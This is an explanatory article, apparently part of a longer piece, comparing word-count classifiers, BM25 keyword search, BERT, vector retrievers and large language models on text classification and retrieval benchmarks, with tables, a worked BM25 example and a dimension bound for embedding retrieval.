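Length explains much of the variation. Llama's lead over word counts averages 17.2 points on the nine data sets whose texts average fewer than 30 words, and 6.3 on the other thirteen. The difference could be due to subject, since five of the nine short sets consist of film-review sentences, but the pattern also appears outside film reviews. The lead is 14.6 points on short tweets and 27.3 on short questions, compared with 4.5 and 10.4 on the two sets of longer Yelp reviews. Word counts don't show when different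 words mean the same thing, and a ten-word question has no room for the synonyms that make up for this in a long review.

Telling keywords matter too. The newsgroup and medical sets have about the same number of documents and categories, yet Llama leads by 0.6 points on one and 10.2 on the other. A message to a hockey group will probably mention hockey. A medical abstract may name a rare disease without naming the category it belongs to, and then the classifier needs either a labelled example with that name or a fact that the text leaves out. (All these data sets are public and most are old, so Llama may have seen some of the test texts before.)

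Large models were more accurate, but they took on average 590 times as long to train and run as the word-count classifiers. On 860,000 medical records, each round of the test took about 43 minutes with a linear support vector machine and 96 hours with Llama 3.1.

### How much of the gap is word order

The gap between word counts and BERT combines several repairs, since BERT uses word order and also brings what it learned in pre-training. Galke, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, included a version of BERT without position vectors, which makes it possible to separate the two roughly. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

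| Method | News, 52 categories | Newsgroups | Medical abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 94.7 | 83.4 | 67.4 | 76.4 |
| Sequences of up to three words | 93.9 | 83.4 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
| BERT without position vectors | 94.7 | 81.5 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| BERT | 96.2 | 87.2 | 71.5 | 86.6 |

The first two rows are support vector machines. On the three topic tasks, BERT without positions does no better than counting single words, so nearly all of its advantage there depends on positions. On film reviews it keeps about four points of its ten-point advantage, presumably because it learned in pre-training that "dreary" and "tedious" are both negative. This split is only approximate, because BERT had learned to rely on its position vectors and removing them may do more harm than the loss of word order alone.

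Negation is one reason why word order matters in reviews. Counting pairs of words catches "not good" but misses "not a particularly good film". Word-counting programs also used to delete "not" as a stop word. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which rates the severity of software flaws, keeps such words in its TF-IDF baseline because negation can change the rating. For example, a flaw that attackers can exploit without a password is worse than one that requires a password.

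Irony is harder to detect because no sequence of words marks it. Recognizing that the praise in "Wonderful, another four-hour delay" is false takes the common-sense knowledge that people dislike delays. None of these benchmarks scores ironic texts separately, so they don't show how much worse word counting does on them.

A method based on word counts scored highest in one of Galke and colleagues' comparisons. The task was to assign subject headings to economics publications, and the data set had more possible labels than any of the others. A simple neural network using TF-IDF weights scored 45.4, against 42.1 for the best BERT-type model. The same network scored 23.2 without the weights, so discounting common words accounted for much of its success.

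Graff, Moctezuma and Téllez (2025), in *Bag-of-Word approach is not dead*, entered word-count systems in 24 competition tasks in English, Spanish and Italian. Their systems finished about 10% behind the winners overall, but less than 2% behind in three tasks on author profiling, which means inferring traits such as a writer's age from their texts. Writers habitually repeat their word choices, and word counts preserve that evidence.

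### Many labelled examples or none

All the classifiers in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark had thousands of labelled examples. A word counter needs them because it starts with no information about what words mean. GPT-3 can work from a few examples in its prompt. With 16 examples per category, or 32 in all, it classified 89.2% of film reviews correctly, according to results that Galke and colleagues collected. That was almost 13 points better than the single-word classifier, which had the whole training set. On the 52 categories of news, however, GPT-3 scored 91.6%, three points below the word counter.

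A likely reason is that categories are partly conventions. Whether a story about Apple's profits belongs under business or technology depends on the people who drew up the labels, so a model has to learn it from labelled examples rather than general knowledge. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort news into four topics without giving it examples, and it scored 91.4. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled stories, scored 94.6. The study did not include a word-count classifier, but Cunha and colleagues' linear one scored 91.8 on the same collection, with a different split between training and test texts. So a method from the 1990s, given enough labelled examples, performs about as well as a large model from 2025 given none.

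The prices differ much more. A million requests cost $6 to $10 with the fine-tuned BERT-type models and $276 to $1,272 with the prompted ones. Claude was more accurate than RoBERTa on long film reviews (96.5 against 94.8), but it cost at least 35 times as much.

Word counting can also outperform a language model when it has more relevant training examples. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers got 89.9% of 1,008 test items right and a small fine-tuned language model got 84.2%. But each TF-IDF classifier had trained on its own task, one of them on 443 personnel texts, while the language model had trained on a general mixture with no personnel texts.

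Labelled examples can't supply every fact that a text leaves unstated. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned BERT-type models with direct questions to larger models of 7 or 8 billion weights in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*. On Chinese hate speech disguised with words that sound alike, the best BERT-type model was right 84.5% of the time and the larger model 68.6%, because the disguises follow patterns that labelled examples reveal. The larger model did better at telling true statements from false ones, with 85.7% against 75.7% for the best BERT-type model. Examples help less with this task because true statements about some countries don't reveal the capital of another. A classifier trained on the larger model's internal vectors reached 89.3%. This comparison didn't include a word counter either, but one would presumably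 struggle even more, since the words in a false statement are usually just as ordinary as those in a true one.

### How BM25 ranks documents

Without labelled examples for a new query, BM25 has to estimate from counts which words matter. For each query word t, it multiplies the word's idf by its adjusted count in the document, and adds up the results:

score(q, d) = Σₜ log₁₀(N / df(t)) × tf / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

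L is again the document's length divided by the average length. Programs calculate idf in slightly different ways. Common settings are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes. "Penicillin" occurs in 10 of them, which gives it an idf of 2, and "allergy" occurs in 100, which gives it an idf of 1. A doctor searches for "penicillin allergy":

| Note | "penicillin" | "allergy" | L | Score |
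|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 0.455 + 1 × 0.455 = 1.36 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 0.893 = 0.89 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 × 0.204 + 1 × 0.204 = 0.61 |
| D: "amoxicillin brought her out in hives" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying raw counts by idf would have scored B at 10 and A at 3. BM25 ranks A first because the tenth "allergy" adds very little to B's score. C contains the same query words as A but is four times the average length, so the match is more likely to be incidental. D gets a score of zero from BM25, though it may be the note the doctor most needs.

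### Keywords against vectors

A neural retriever can find note D because its vectors place "amoxicillin" near "penicillin" and "hives" near "allergy", but it must first have learned those connections. BEIR, a 2021 collection of search tasks from many fields, tests retrievers on material unlike their training data. BM25 was hard to beat on these tasks, and several vector retrievers that had done well on material like their training data did worse than BM25.

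*Latent Terms* (2026) gives scores for BM25 and SPLADE-v2 on 15 BEIR data sets. SPLADE is a neural model that still matches words but can add related ones that the text doesn't contain. It averages 0.450 to BM25's 0.419. Its big leads are on general questions, such as 0.469 against 0.285 for questions people typed into Google. BM25 is ahead on six sets, four of them scientific or medical, though mostly by small amounts (0.680 against 0.673 on COVID-19 research, 0.686 against 0.628 on scientific claims). In finance, SPLADE leads by 0.287 to 0.249. Specialist vocabulary therefore removes much of the neural model's advantage, but it doesn't always favour keywords. Rare technical terms are good search words, and a neural model has had the least chance to learn them.

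Vector search has a further weakness that better training can't fully remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered retrievers that turn each document into a single vector of d numbers. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query should rank exactly that set on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between its scores and the rest. (The vectors all have length 1.) Then

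C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof has three steps:

1. Each set needs its own query vector.
2. Two query vectors that pick out different sets must be at least 2γ apart, or one of them would fail to keep the required gap.
3. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the volumes gives the limit.

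With γ = 0.1, a retriever that could return any 100 out of a million documents would need at least 425 numbers per vector. To return any 1,000, it would need at least 3,296. Large search engines usually use fewer than 1,000 numbers per vector. Nobody needs every possible set, and the theorem doesn't show which sets a retriever will be unable to return. BM25 avoids this problem because its vectors have a position for every word in the vocabulary.

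To see whether this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. It comes with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each of which has two right answers. The best vector retrievers returned at most about 20% of the right answers in their first hundred results, while BM25 returned nearly all of them.

The theorem explains only part of the result. In a smaller version of the test with 46 descriptions, vectors of 12 numbers are enough to represent all the right answers, yet models whose vectors have thousands of numbers still failed. Training one of them on similar questions hardly helped. The test also suits BM25 unusually well, because the test's builders used BM25 to help remove overlapping items from the list of likes. When they replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses",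 BM25's score fell by more than 89% and that of a leading vector model fell by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the vector models.

### Letting a language model choose the keywords

A person who knows medicine can help BM25 find documents it would otherwise miss by searching for "amoxicillin hives" as well as "penicillin allergy". A language model can also supply these related terms, leaving the search program only to match them. Large language models also cover far more technical terms than WordNet, whose gaps had hampered Voorhees's attempts to expand queries.

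Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, tested this on computer code. (Grep is a standard program that finds exact strings in files.) Given a description of a change to a program, the search had to find the files that a programmer had edited. A Qwen model with 122 billion weights read the description and guessed which function names, file names and error messages the code might contain. Xue and colleagues added these guesses to the query. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right files are near the top of the first ten:

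| Description of the change | Vector search | BM25 | BM25 with guessed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited problem reports | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.613 |
| Programmers' own notes, 2022 | 0.572 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| Programmers' own notes, 2023 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.603 |
| Programmers' own notes, 2026 | 0.597 | 0.539 | 0.651 |

With the guessed words, BM25 goes from behind vector search to ahead of it in every row, although only the lead in the first row is too large to put down to chance. In one control, names from the code closed the gap but search phrases in ordinary English didn't. In the other, vector search gained only 0.03 to 0.07 from the same guesses, since its vectors had already captured some of the knowledge in them.

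On changes that programmers proposed after the Qwen model's release, BM25 with guessed words still beat vector search by 0.094, so the model hadn't memorised the answers. It could still have known the names used in these well-known programs. A model might guess much less well for a company's private code or an unusual archive.

The comparison also shows that a test's setup can easily make BM25 look worse than it is. Earlier tests often cut files into short pieces because vector models can't process long ones, and then ran BM25 on the same pieces. Running BM25 on whole files reduced vector search's lead on the edited reports from 0.121 to 0.034.

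BM25 and vector search succeed on different queries. BM25 was strictly better on about a quarter of the edited reports, but neither trained classifiers nor language models could predict which ones. Merging the two rankings worked better than choosing between them. On 539 queries held back for a final test, the merged ranking scored 0.551, vector search alone 0.533 and BM25 alone 0.432. Egozi and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2011 from combining word matching with Wikipedia concepts.

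### Searching in several rounds

In these code tests the model wrote its keywords once, without seeing any results. A model that controls the whole search can correct itself. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) describes such a system as one in which the model decides what to search for, how many queries to send and whether the results are good enough. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built one around BM25:

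1. The model writes a short keyword query.
2. BM25 ranks the collection and stores the first 1,000 documents, but shows the model excerpts from only five.
3. The model looks further down the list, opens a document, or writes a new query using a clue it has found.
4. It answers when it has enough evidence, or when its time is nearly up.

They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and about 100,000 documents. Earlier systems on the same benchmark gave the model a single search tool that returned five documents:

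| Model and system | Correct with BM25 | Correct with vector search |
|---|---|---|
| o3, earlier system | 50.8% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5, earlier system | 58.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5, Pi-Serini | 74.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini | 83.1% | – |

In the earlier systems, where only the search method differed, vector search was ahead by about 15 points. Pi-Serini closes that gap with keyword search, but it also changes the tools, the number of stored results and BM25's settings. Nobody ran vector search inside Pi-Serini, so the table shows that keyword search can be good enough for this task, not that it is better than vector search.

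Changing only the settings, k from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% on a sample of 100 questions. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word add 1.7 times as much to the document's score as one occurrence when k is 0.9, and 7.4 times as much when k is 25. The documents average more than 5,000 words, so a single mention is weak evidence that a document is relevant. Hsu and colleagues chose the new settings using questions from the same benchmark, which may inflate the result somewhat.

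With GPT-5.5, BM25's stored lists contained 94.7% of the documents needed as evidence, but the model received excerpts from only 73.6%. Results also depend on how a model responds to a wrong guess. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a model searching for a ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside might try a famous chain first. When a guess didn't fit the details, GPT-5.5 tended to go back to the original clues, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same wrong candidate.

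Xue and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that Pi-Serini lacks, though on code. They tested the same model on 96 programming tasks with either grep, a keyword index or a vector index. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04 between the tools. On a subset of 30 tasks, that share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across three language models.
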